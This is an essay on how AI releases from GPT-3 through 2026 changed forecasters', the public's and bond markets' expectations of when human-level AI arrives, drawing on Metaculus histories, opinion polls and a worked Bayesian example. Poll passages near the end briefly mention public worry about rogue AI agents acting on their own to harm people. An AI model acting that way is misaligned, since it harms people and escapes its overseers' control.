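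Newspaper coverage followed within days. Dale (2020), in *GPT-3*, judged that there was far more of it than a technical advance in language processing normally gets. Headlines in the technology press mostly mixed praise with doubt. The BBC asked "Have we seen our future?", and the Telegraph told its readers to be very worried about AI-generated text. Dale found the articles generally calmer than their headlines. Mind Matters (2020) quotes an Independent article whose headline described a "mind-blowing" tool that could design websites and prescribe medicine. Further down, the article reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the hype was "way too much".

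OpenAI published GPT-3's scores in May, about seven weeks before the excitement began in July. The model's measured abilities did not change in between, so most people were reacting to the demonstrations rather than the scores. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) even dates GPT-3's unveiling to July.

### What GPT-3 could and could not do

Earlier language models usually needed further training on thousands of examples before they could do a new task well. With GPT-3, users could instead put a few examples, typically 10 to 100, before their question, and the model learned the task from these without any change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested this ability on dozens of tasks and compared eight models of different sizes, the largest of which was GPT-3.

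| Task, with a few examples supplied | GPT-3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 71.2% | 68.0% for the best earlier system, which could look up documents |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 86.4% | 68.0% for the best earlier system |
| Word analogies from a college entrance exam | 65.2% | 57% for the average applicant |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 100% | About half right for the next-largest model |
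| Adding three-digit numbers | 80.2% | Under 10% for the next-largest model |
| Adding five-digit numbers | 9–10% | Under 10% for the next-largest model |
| Factual questions answerable from Wikipedia | 29.9% | 44.5% for the best earlier system |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.4% | None of the models could do it |

GPT-3 had not simply memorized the sums. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17 of them. Many of its wrong answers came from failing to carry a one.

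OpenAI tested whether people could recognise GPT-3's writing. Groups of about 80 Americans read short news articles and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. They were right 86% of the time when the machine was a deliberately bad model, but only 52% of the time when it was GPT-3, compared with 50% for guessing.

GPT-3 did little better than chance at deciding whether one sentence implied another. It had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge, and in longer texts it sometimes contradicted itself. Brown and colleagues wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits" and that developers would probably have to add other methods, such as learning from human judgements or images.

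A careful reader could therefore learn from the paper that the loss had kept falling almost exactly as the scaling laws predicted while computing power grew another hundredfold, and that the researchers doubted this would be enough.

### Admirers and critics

In *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, a collection of short essays from July 2020, the philosopher David Chalmers called GPT-3 one of the most interesting and important AI systems ever produced. Its breadth impressed him more than its fluent conversation. Earlier systems had excelled in single domains such as game-playing, whereas GPT-3 showed "hints of general intelligence". Chalmers also thought it was closer than any other system to passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, but he added that this did not mean it was close to passing.

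Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, tested everyday reasoning and reached the opposite conclusion. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague who had it ran their prompts. In one, a person pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 had a lawyer with a stained suit go to court in a bathing suit. Marcus and Davis argued that GPT-2 had failed in the same ways, that far more training data had helped only a little, and that GPT-3 had learned how words go together without learning about the world.

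Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti were harsher, dismissing the idea that GPT-3 was the beginning of general AI as "merely uninformed science fiction". They based this on tests of mathematics, meaning and ethics. Blunt's *Imitating Imitation*, which quotes their dismissal, finds significant flaws in those tests.

Admirers and critics mostly agreed that GPT-3 was fluent and unreliable. They disagreed about whether later models would be more reliable, and neither side's examples could settle that. Dale notes that many of the impressive outputs were the best of several attempts. The Guardian printed an essay headlined "A robot wrote this entire article", but its editors had assembled it from the best parts of eight GPT-3 essays.

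The failures were selected too. When Marcus and Davis's juice question was made multiple-choice and given an introduction about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly answered that the drink was safe. Marcus and Davis objected that users can't know in advance which wording will work. That is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3 for advice, but forecasters can treat an ability that appears under some wordings as a hint of what a later model might do under most of them.

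The rate of improvement would have been more useful than either collection of examples. Dale cites Gwern, who had experimented with both models and estimated that getting a piece of fiction worth showing took about 100 attempts with GPT-2 and about five with GPT-3. The estimate reflects one person's taste, but it implies a twentyfold improvement between models that OpenAI announced 15 months apart. That makes it hard to agree with Marcus and Davis that too little had changed, at least for fiction.

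### How many people it reached

Very few people could try GPT-3. In September 2020 OpenAI reported tens of thousands of applications for access. *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (OpenAI, March 2021) reported that tens of thousands of developers were using the interface. OpenAI gave the same figure in November 2021, when it abolished the waiting list. Even 100,000 developers, all of them American, would have made up only about 0.04% of American adults.

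Other people used GPT-3 through the 300 or so applications that these developers had built. By March 2021 the model was producing 4.5 billion words a day. If a typical user received 1,000 words, that would be 4.5 million users a day worldwide. But much of the text probably went into search tools and summaries of customer feedback, whose users had no reason to know that it came from GPT-3.

More people heard of GPT-3 than used it. Marcus and Davis mention that hundreds of media outlets had written about it by August, but deliprao's *GPT-3 and a Typology of Hype* said it had gone viral "at least in Tech Twitter". Daily Nous, the philosophy news site that published Chalmers's essay, later wrote that most of its readers had not heard of GPT-3 in July 2020 and had no idea what a large language model was.

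Readers of an academic news site were probably more likely than most people to have noticed GPT-3's release. At a guess, fewer than one in ten British or American adults would have recognised the name by the end of 2020. Somewhat more may have seen a headline about a robot that writes. The polls of public timelines compared earlier include none between 2018 and 2023, so they can't show whether any of these people changed their forecasts.

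### How far a release should change a forecast

Made-up numbers can show how far a release should move people who start from different beliefs. Suppose human-level AI will arrive in 2035 if scaling works, meaning that bigger models of the current kind lead to it, and in 2070 if scaling doesn't work and other ideas are needed. Someone who thinks scaling will work with probability p then has an expected date of 2070 − 35p.

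Suppose also that results as good as GPT-3's had a probability of 0.8 if scaling works and 0.3 if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a prior probability p that scaling works rises to 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.3(1 − p)). A person who started at 30% would move to 0.24 / 0.45, or 53%.

Excited headlines would be almost as likely if scaling were failing, so suppose their probability is 0.9 if scaling works and 0.8 if it doesn't.

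| Person | Chance that scaling works, before and after | Expected date, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer who understands the results | 30% → 53% | 2059.5 → 2051.3 |
| Follower of the research | 80% → 91% | 2042.0 → 2038.0 |
| Newcomer who sees only headlines | 30% → 33% | 2059.5 → 2058.6 |

The newcomer who understands the results changes their forecast by eight years, and the follower changes theirs by four. Both learned the same thing and reasoned correctly, but the follower had already expected most of it. The headline reader is right to change their forecast by less than a year.

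If GPT-3 had turned out no better than GPT-2, both forecasts would have moved later, the newcomer's to about 2066 and the follower's to about 2051. A failure would have moved the follower's date more than the success did, because the follower already expected good results. Both forecasts track progress, since they respond to good and bad results alike.

A reader can arrive at a sensible date for a bad reason. If the headline reader sees eight excited articles and treats each as fresh evidence, each one multiplies the odds on scaling by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and all eight together multiply them by about 2.6. The reader's date moves to about 2052, almost the same date the newcomer reached by understanding the results. But all eight articles are about one event, so they should count as little more than one. If scaling had been failing, this reader would probably have seen the same articles and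 changed the date by the same amount.

The example also shows how much the disagreement between GPT-3's admirers and critics affects the forecast. Marcus and Davis thought a model could become very fluent without getting any closer to understanding. Someone who agrees with them might give GPT-3's results a probability of 0.7, rather than 0.3, even if scaling doesn't lead to human-level AI. A newcomer with that view should move from 2059.5 to about 2058.5. The critics could therefore accept every score in the paper and still be right, given their view, to change their dates by only about a year.

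Real forecasts are more complicated because people consider more than two possible dates, and few could say how likely GPT-3's results were if a given date was right.

### Was GPT-3 a surprise?

In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known AI risk researchers, argued about who had been surprised by GPT-3. Yudkowsky had written scornfully of people who get "caught flatfooted" by GPT-3 and other advances, which Christiano found condescending and probably wrong. Christiano replied that GPT-3 was much closer to what he had expected than to what Yudkowsky had, but that it was hard to tell who had been surprised because neither had stated a prediction beforehand.

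Yudkowsky agreed that predictions were needed. He thought it was not enough to say afterwards that one wasn't surprised by a development, and that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, deserved some credit for clearly predicting this one in advance. Christiano expected trends to continue, while Yudkowsky thought they might continue or break. He added that after an event, somebody can always draw a straight line that leads to it, because they now know which graph to draw.

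The paper's results support both of them to some extent. Extrapolating the loss curve would have predicted GPT-3's loss closely, and average scores across 42 benchmarks rose fairly steadily with model size. Christiano expected this sort of progress. But accuracy on three-digit addition jumped from under 10% to 80% between the two largest models, and nobody could have predicted that from the loss curve.

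GPT-3's developers were also partly surprised. In a press statement also titled *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Amodei said the team had set out to build a language model ten times larger than any before, and that the ability to learn from a few examples had "emerged" from it. Brown and colleagues had thought it plausible that this ability would improve with size, so the improvement itself did not surprise them, though its extent may have. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a discussion among researchers who found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a bigger model and more data. Several of them expected the trend to continue.

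A February 2020 article by the journalist Karen Hao, quoted on the blog New Savanna (2022), gives one indication of what insiders believed before GPT-3's release. It describes an annual vote in which OpenAI's employees guessed when AGI would arrive. Half bet that it was likely within 15 years, or by about 2035. Metaculus users were then predicting 2050 for a weaker kind of general AI. OpenAI's staff had chosen to work at a company that was trying to build AGI, so they may have been optimistic before they had any inside knowledge. Still, an insider who already expected AGI by 2035 had little reason to change that forecast when GPT-3 came out.

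Christiano and Yudkowsky then looked for a future event they disagreed about, and settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano first put the probability below 4%, then raised it to 8% after looking at old problems. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 points in July 2025, reaching the gold-medal standard.

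Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now put two-thirds of their trust in Yudkowsky. That is a modest shift, and it bears only indirectly on GPT-3. Without forecasts from 2019, neither of them can show that they predicted GPT-3.

### Metaculus's dates from 2020 to 2026

Metaculus users did put their forecasts on record. They are volunteers interested in forecasting and technology, so they don't represent the public, but they should have been the outsiders most likely to revise their forecasts after a release.

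Metaculus opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* to forecasts on 18 January 2020, about four months before the GPT-3 paper. To qualify, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a single system must be able to do things that a typical college graduate finds easy, including the mathematics section of a college entrance exam, and to explain how it works. It must also explore all 24 rooms of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

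| When | Predicted date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 |
| August 2020 | 2032 | 12 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | About 25 |
| Early spring 2022 | October 2042 | About 20 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | 14 |
| 19 April 2022 | November 2032 | 11 |
| End of October 2022 | 2028 | 5–6 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | Under 3 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | Under 2 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 2 |

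The forecast dates given for August 2020 and October 2021 come from a forum comment written in April 2022. A second commenter remembered the forecast in November 2020 as 2032, which is consistent with those dates. The rise during 2021 also matches charts readers posted under Chris_Leong's 2023 article, though those charts track a harder Metaculus question about general AI.

The figures for 2022 are easier to check. *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022), an earlier post by the same forecaster, reported a date of 2036, six years sooner than before. That implies a previous date of 2042, which matches The Decoder's figure for about that time. A week later, New Savanna reported a date of November 2032 without saying which question it came from. It must have been the weaker question, since forecasts on the harder one were still around 2040 that October.

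The forecast dates moved about 18 years earlier in the months around GPT-3's release, 15 years later over the following year or so, and then more than 20 years earlier between late 2021 and spring 2023. Since then they have drifted later. The proposed explanations are that forecasters responded to news, that new forecasters joined, or that the question is so narrow that its answer has little to do with general AI.

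News best explains the fall in Metaculus's forecast date in April 2022. The date came forward by about ten years in a matter of weeks, too fast for a gradual change in who was forecasting to be the cause. Leong attributed the fall to recent papers, and Google had just announced PaLM, a language model about three times the size of GPT-3. The public had hardly heard of PaLM, but ChatGPT reached them at the end of that year. New Savanna checked whether ChatGPT had moved Metaculus and concluded, "If so, not by much." Metaculus users behaved like the follower in the example, who has little left to learn when a product appears.

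It is less certain that news caused the median forecast to fall in 2020. The timing fits GPT-3's release well, but according to The Decoder, only about 20 people were forecasting at the start. In a group that small, a few newcomers who predicted early dates could have moved the median by years.

It explains the 2021 rise worst. One commenter suggested that people had expected GPT-4 and moved their dates later when it didn't appear. That would be reasonable in principle, since the lack of a release is evidence too, but the evidence would have to be very strong. In the made-up example, moving a date from 2042 to 2057 means cutting the chance that scaling works from 80% to 37%. That requires evidence about seven times as likely if scaling fails as if it works, whereas GPT-3's results favoured scaling by less than three to one. A year without GPT-4 is hardly evidence that strong, and Gwern remembered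 2021 as a year full of research in favour of scaling.

An influx of new forecasters is a more plausible explanation for that period. The number of people forecasting had grown to 747 by spring 2023. If those who joined after the first excitement were more sceptical, the median would have risen without anyone changing their mind. Checking this would require the histories of individual forecasters, not just the median Metaculus displays. The two explanations also overlap, since people often join a site like this because of something in the news.

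Narrow criteria can't cause a swing by themselves, because they stayed the same throughout, but they can make one larger. In April 2022 a commenter warned that AI had already almost solved the four tasks in the question, and that solving them would fall far short of automating all human work. Leong conceded that the criteria weren't quite what people usually mean by AGI. When existing systems can almost do what a question requires, one good language model can close much of the gap, and the forecast date should move a long way. The same model might justify a much smaller change in a forecast of HLMI.

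Some of the forecasts also contradicted each other. In March 2023 a reader of Chris_Leong's post pointed out that Metaculus users expected superintelligence 42.6 months after weakly general AI. Yet they expected the harder kind of general AI about eight years after the weak kind. Superintelligence would then arrive years before a system that merely matches people. Different users may have answered each question, but anyone who cited a date from the site would have given a very different timeline depending on which question they used.

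Yudkowsky made a more basic complaint in April 2022, when the forecast date moved about five years earlier on evidence that hadn't changed Yudkowsky's own view at all. Yudkowsky asked the forecasters what they thought their forecast would be three years later, in effect applying the drift test. Within a month the date moved earlier by about as much again, and Yudkowsky later claimed this as a successful prediction.

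A critic objected that such a jumpy forecast was bound to drop by five years at some point in the next three, and that most Metaculus users would have predicted this. That is a fair reply to a claim about a temporary drop, but this drop lasted. In July 2025 the forecast date was May 2027, at least five years earlier than any of the dates from April 2022. Yudkowsky was right this time to suspect that the forecasters were moving too slowly, though one correct call about one series is weak evidence of a general habit.

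Since 2023 the problem has been the reverse. The predicted date slipped by 16 months between spring 2023 and July 2025. In August 2025 Metaculus showed 19 April 2027, and by June 2026 the date had slipped by another 14 months. AI improved quickly in those ten months, and the experts and superforecasters on LEAP's panel came to expect more from it. An influx of new forecasters can't explain the second slip, because their number barely rose, from 1,674 to about 1,700.

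The latest value, from June 2026, is 23 June 2028, and Metaculus users put the middle half of their probability between November 2026 and March 2032. The question's wording probably explains much of the delay, because somebody has to devise the system, test it on every task and announce the result. A model that wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad should have no trouble with a college entrance exam, but no AI company has much to gain from testing whether its best model can get through 24 rooms of a 1980s video game. A forecaster who thinks AI could already do most of this may still choose a late date, because nobody seems to be in a hurry to run the test.

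## Public reactions from ChatGPT to the AI proofs of 2026

Before ChatGPT, few people learned from AI releases because few could try them. People who wanted to try GPT-3 had to apply for access or use another company's product that was built on it. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI put ChatGPT on a free website, where anyone could type a question and judge the answer.

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked adults four times how much they had heard about ChatGPT. Pew Research Center (2025) gives these results:

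| When | A lot | A little | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 18% | 39% | 42% |
| July 2023 | 24% | 48% | 27% |
| February 2024 | 22% | 44% | 34% |
| February–March 2025 | 34% | 46% | 20% |

Fifteen weeks after ChatGPT's release, more than half of American adults had heard of it. Probably fewer than one in ten knew GPT-3's name seven months after its release. Awareness of ChatGPT then seemed to fall by six points between July 2023 and February 2024. Few people can have forgotten ChatGPT in that time, and Pew's samples are normally large enough to keep sampling error well below six points. Poll answers can evidently move by that much for no obvious reason, so a small shift in another survey may not reflect a real change.

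Use of ChatGPT has grown more steadily. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 18% of adults used it in 2023, 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026. Use in 2026 ranged from 61% among people under 30 to 19% among those aged 65 or over. Until 2026, Pew asked only people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they used it. Dropping that restriction probably explains little of the latest rise, since people who had never heard of ChatGPT are unlikely to have been using it.

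Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults for Pew in February 2026 and found that about half used a chatbot and about a quarter used one every day. The other half may be hard to reach through chatbots, since roughly seven in ten non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year, and six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason.

### What a first conversation could show

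The timing of the public's surprise at ChatGPT depended mainly on a product decision. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model early in 2022, and had been selling access to similar models without a waiting list since November 2021. If OpenAI had built the ChatGPT website a year later, most people would have been surprised a year later, even though the research had gone the same way.

People's surprise at ChatGPT is more informative, because it depended on what researchers had achieved. A website that offered GPT-2 would have impressed far fewer people. But even a simple program can impress people in conversation. In the 1960s, some users of ELIZA felt that it understood them, although it mostly turned their own statements back into questions.

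A first conversation also shows how good AI is, but not how fast it is improving. Suppose human-level AI is at 100 on some scale, and someone who last heard about AI when it was at 10 tries ChatGPT and finds it at 30. If they know the 20-point gain took four years, they should expect the remaining 70 points to take 14 years at the same rate. If they think it took one year, they should expect the rest to take three and a half. The numbers are made up, but a real newcomer who had missed the previous few years of research could easily have mistaken several years of progress for one.

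Dupont and colleagues ran an American version of their British poll in March 2023, with 2,052 adults. Of these, 42% said AI was developing faster than expected, 35% said about as expected, and 6% said slower.

That ratio is hard to interpret because many respondents, including the 27% who had first heard of AI within the past year, can't have had much of an expectation. The ratio also doesn't prove that the public's earlier forecasts were unreasonable, because everyone was reacting to the same few months of news, and a single unexpected development can surprise almost everybody in the same direction.

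Young adults were only slightly more likely than older adults to find progress faster than expected, although more of them had used ChatGPT. Half of those under 35 had used it, compared with a third of all adults, which implies about a quarter of people aged 35 and over. Using ChatGPT could still have contributed to people's surprise. If it made a person 20 points more likely to answer "faster", a 25-point difference in use would separate the age groups by only five points. Young people may also have expected more from AI to begin with.

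Even estimates of how many people have used ChatGPT depend on who answers the survey. A third of Public First's American sample had used it by March 2023, almost twice the share Pew found in 2023. Public First's respondents were probably more eager than most people to try new software, and may also have been quicker to notice progress.

On average, these Americans expected human-level AGI between 2023 and 2029, and 28% thought it already existed. The British respondents, whom Public First polled in the same month, expected it between 2030 and 2039, and 21% thought it already existed. AI had advanced equally far for both groups, so progress can't explain the difference. But the true gap may be small, because these answers are ranges of years. If the typical American answer was close to 2029 and the typical British one close to 2030, a few more people answering "already" would have been enough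 to put the two countries in different ranges.

Many of those who answered "already" probably took the ability to hold a conversation as the sign of human-level AI, as 46% of the British respondents did. They were responding to real progress, but later research could not change their estimate of when human-level AI arrived.

### Surveys before and after ChatGPT

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, ran its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey a year before ChatGPT's release and again a few months after. It surveyed 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021, then asked a separate sample of 1,169 the same questions between April and June 2023. The institute reports that on two of the questions, the 2023 respondents expected sentient AI, meaning AI that can have feelings or experiences, significantly sooner than the 2021 respondents did. The median answer in 2023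 was five years.

AIMS asked people to guess how many years it would be until AI was sentient. The number fell significantly between the two samples, which a habit of always answering "five years" can't explain. Either people changed their minds or the samples differed in some way that the institute's balancing by age, income and other characteristics didn't remove.

AIMS can't show how far ChatGPT moved the dates that Americans gave for AGI. The institute also asked about AGI and human-level AI in 2023, when 10% of respondents thought that ChatGPT was sentient, but the reported shift concerns only sentience. People may change their minds about whether AI is sentient without changing their minds about its abilities, because an AI could do every job better than people without feeling anything.

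The difference in answers between late 2021 and spring 2023 also doesn't isolate the effect of ChatGPT, because other developments in that period could have changed them. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, made headlines by suggesting that one of the company's chatbots might be sentient, which bears directly on the question whose answers changed. Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, came out in August 2022. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the same month as an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Respondents in 2023 also reported seeing more stories about AI, according to the Sentience Institute's main report for that year.

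A better study would survey the same people shortly before and after a release, and compare those who had heard of it with those who had not. ChatGPT's release suited this design because 42% of Americans still had not heard of ChatGPT in March 2023. If their predicted dates had moved as much as everyone else's, ChatGPT would be very unlikely to have caused the change.

The institute ran a third wave of AIMS in November and December 2024. In the nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults, 17% believed that sentient AI already existed, compared with 20% in 2023. Sampling error alone could produce a three-point difference between samples of this size. But the belief evidently didn't spread over that year and a half, even though AI improved a great deal and Americans' use of ChatGPT rose considerably.

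*What does the American public really think of AI?* describes two surveys about artificial general intelligence (AGI) by Jason Jones and Steven Skiena of Stony Brook University. They surveyed nearly 500 Americans in March 2021 and a different group of nearly 500 in April 2023. They defined AGI as a computer system able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. People in the second group believed more strongly that building one was possible, and they were more firmly against giving it human rights. Opinion on whether anyone should build one had not changed significantly.

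Between the two surveys, Google closed the service that Jones and Skiena had used for the first, so they recruited the second group through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, by Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), shows how much the source of participants can affect survey results. During the 2024 wave of AIMS, they asked 1,510 people from Prolific the same questions as the nationally representative sample. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. In the Prolific group, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or an AI, compared with 29% of the representative sample.

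The Prolific group was also more likely to think sentient AI was possible (41% to 35%). If beliefs about AGI follow a similar pattern, changing the source of respondents could have produced some of the rise that Jones and Skiena found. The size of this effect is unclear because Google's samples had their own peculiarities and nobody ran the two services side by side in 2021.

Even if the whole rise was real, it concerns whether AGI is possible. Someone who used to think machines could never match people, and now thinks they might in 2150, has changed their mind about that without expecting AGI soon. ChatGPT may have persuaded many people in this way. That would be a sensible response to seeing a machine do something they had thought impossible for machines, but they would know no more than before about when AGI will arrive.

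### Everyday use and the best models

About half of American adults now use AI, but most of them can't follow its progress through their own use because they use it for things that no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. According to Gottfried and colleagues, searching for information is among the most common uses, at about four in ten adults. Models already answer everyday questions nearly as well as possible, so a person who asks for a recipe can't tell an AI that completes two-hour programming tasks from one that completes week-long ones.

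People also tend to encounter weaker models than the ones that make the news. For most of ChatGPT's first 18 months, its free version ran on GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 cost $20 a month. Six in ten Americans read the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. Search engines have to produce these almost instantly and at very low cost, so they presumably can't use the slowest and most capable models. A reader who notices a silly mistake in a summary may conclude that AI is still bad at simple facts. At most about one in ten Americans used Anthropic's Claude in February 2026, nine months before it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

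Frequent releases also make progress harder to notice. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) lists major model releases by four leading companies, with one in the last weeks of 2022, six in 2023, seven in 2024 and 16 in 2025. When the same amount of progress is spread over more releases, each one improves less on the last, and people who judge the field by the size of those improvements may think it is slowing down.

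In late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came 97 days after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 came 29 days after that. If time horizons (the length of programming task that a model can complete) were doubling every 135 days, as ryan_greenblatt estimated for that year, they would grow by an average of about 65% in the first interval and 16% in the second. Few users would notice a 16% increase, but two years of growth at the same rate would multiply the time horizon by more than 40.

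GPT-5 disappointed many people when it was released in August 2025. Many users had waited for it since GPT-4 and hoped for a similar leap. Some were also upset to lose GPT-4o, an older model whose manner they preferred, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Complaints about the model's manner were not evidence about when machines will match people, but they affected what everyone else heard about the release.

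How large a step GPT-5 seemed also depended on what a person had been using before. Subscribers who had spent months with o3, the OpenAI model that had done well on FrontierMath, may have noticed little difference, while people on the free plan, who had rarely or never used a reasoning model, could have noticed a large one. People who follow the research had METR's estimate that GPT-5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person a little over two hours. The estimate disappointed some of them too, but they could use it to work out how far to move their forecasts.

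The largest gap is between public models and those that companies keep for themselves. Leading mathematicians set up First Proof as a test of research mathematics. Scientific American reports that in its pilot round in February 2026, companies' internal efforts, which the magazine calls opaque, did far better than their public models. Part of the difference may have come from extra computing power or human help, so it doesn't measure the gap between the models alone.

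Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. If companies hold such models back, people who base their predictions on public releases will see little progress and may predict a later date for human-level AI, even though models becoming too capable to release is a reason to expect it sooner.

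### Concern and dates in the polls of 2026

Americans have become used to the idea that AI is moving quickly. In Pew's February 2026 survey, about two-thirds thought it was advancing too fast, and only 2% too slowly. On 8 October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported almost the same figure, 64%, from a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation.

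Between the two polls, METR's longest time horizon rose from about 12 hours in February to about a work week by November, and OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September. The share of Americans who thought AI was developing too fast hardly changed, although the two pollsters' results aren't exactly comparable.

Asking people whether AI is moving "too fast" is a poor way to measure their timelines, even if everyone answers thoughtfully, partly because the question compares the speed of AI with the speed a person would like. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2080 can find that too fast if they think society needs two centuries to prepare, while someone who expects it in 2028 and is looking forward to it can find progress too slow. A person who already thought in February that AI was moving much too fast would also have had no stronger answer to give in October.

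Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The question did not specify when. 30% wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. These answers don't show whether people expected such systems in two years or in 40.

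Quinnipiac University Poll also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll on 18–21 September, reported a rapid rise in concern. Both could be right, since people can grow more worried about AI's dangers to the world without expecting more harm in their daily lives. Quinnipiac's release mentions recent warnings about rogue AI agents, and such news could easily raise concern without being evidence of how near human-level AI is.

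Political differences also suggest that concern depends on much besides progress. In YouGov's poll, 53% of Democrats thought the risks of AI were very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, though all three groups were judging the same technology. They may hear different news, trust different people to control AI, or give different weight to the same dangers. The groups could differ in these ways while expecting the same AI timeline, and the poll would look much the same if their timelines differed.

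CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow development but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances. These views reflect beliefs about what AI will be able to do, but worry is a poor guide to when people expect it to happen. In the UC Merced experiment, even a 34-year difference in when job-threatening AI would arrive did not significantly affect how alarmed people were.

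Respondents also mean different things by "AI." When Pew asked what technology first came to mind, about three in ten named chatbots and about one in ten named robots or science fiction. Someone thinking of ChatGPT and someone thinking of *The Terminator* could both say they are worried about AI while having different machines and different times in mind.

### The public and the Riemann proof

From 16 to 20 July, two months before the Navier–Stokes announcement, YouGov (2026) asked 1,110 Americans to compare AI with people at three kinds of question. On questions of fact, 44% thought AI was better and 18% thought it was worse. On questions that need complex reasoning, 33% thought it was better and 28% worse, and on questions that need creativity, 25% thought it was better and 37% worse. AI systems had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad about a year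 before the poll.

People who used AI a lot were more likely to prefer it on all three. They may have learned from experience what it could do, but it is just as plausible that people with a high opinion of AI use it more. A single poll can't distinguish between these explanations. The public was divided about AI's reasoning weeks before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem.

The Riemann proof came out on 20 November. YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026), dated the next day, is a one-question poll on whether AI will be able to solve mathematical problems that defeat the best human mathematicians. The best mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century and a half, so anyone who knew about the proof and accepted it could have replied that AI had already solved such a problem.

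This makes the question a better test of what people had heard than of what they predicted. A "no" on 21 November would mostly have come from people who did not know about the proof, doubted it, or credited the mathematician who had guided the search. If YouGov asked the question on its listed date, respondents had had only about a day to hear the news. The people behind the checking software endorsed the proof only that same day. The answers therefore reflect, at best, the first hours of the public reaction. To show what the proof changed, YouGov would have to compare them with answers to the same question from before 20 November and from some weeks later.

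Anyone could try ChatGPT and form an opinion, but almost everyone has to rely on somebody else's verdict on a proof that is millions of lines long. They also need to know how hard the problem was. Someone who already thinks computers are good at mathematics, because calculators are, may not find the news remarkable.

Polling on chess suggests that knowledge of what AI can do can spread slowly. In Public First's American poll, only 54% thought AI could play chess at a human level, compared with 66% in the British one. Even allowing for boxes that people left unticked, 54% is low, because millions of people play chess and Deep Blue's victory was among the most famous events in computing history. Far fewer people know even roughly what the Riemann hypothesis is about than know about chess.

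### Bond prices around model releases

Financial markets are a useful comparison to polls about AI. Pollsters ask about AI a few times a year, usually in different words, while bond prices change every trading day and investors lose money if they ignore something important. However, the people who set bond prices are far from typical members of the public.

A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding the bond until the borrower repays it. When investors want a bond more, its price rises and its yield falls. People who expect AI to make them much richer, or to kill them, have less reason to save. According to a simple economic theory, both beliefs should reduce demand for bonds and push yields up.

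Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bond yields before and after 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from the launch of ChatGPT to the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Yields on long-term bonds fell around these releases. At some maturities the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points, and yields were still lower about six weeks after the release. Much of the movement began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers had already seen some of the models.

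Many other things move bond prices, so Andrews and Farboodi checked how often chance would produce such a fall. They repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates, keeping the number of dates in each year the same. The result was statistically significant for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, even after they allowed for the number of bonds tested (p = 0.039), but not for a window of 30 days on either side (p = 0.13).

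They then used Metaculus to sort the releases into good and bad news about the speed of progress. The site's predicted date for general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. The fall in yields came mostly around the 17. Around the other 13, yields moved too little to rule out chance. The more the Metaculus date moved earlier around a release, the more the yield on 20-year bonds tended to fall, with a rank correlation of 0.59 over the shorter window but only 0.17 over the longer one.

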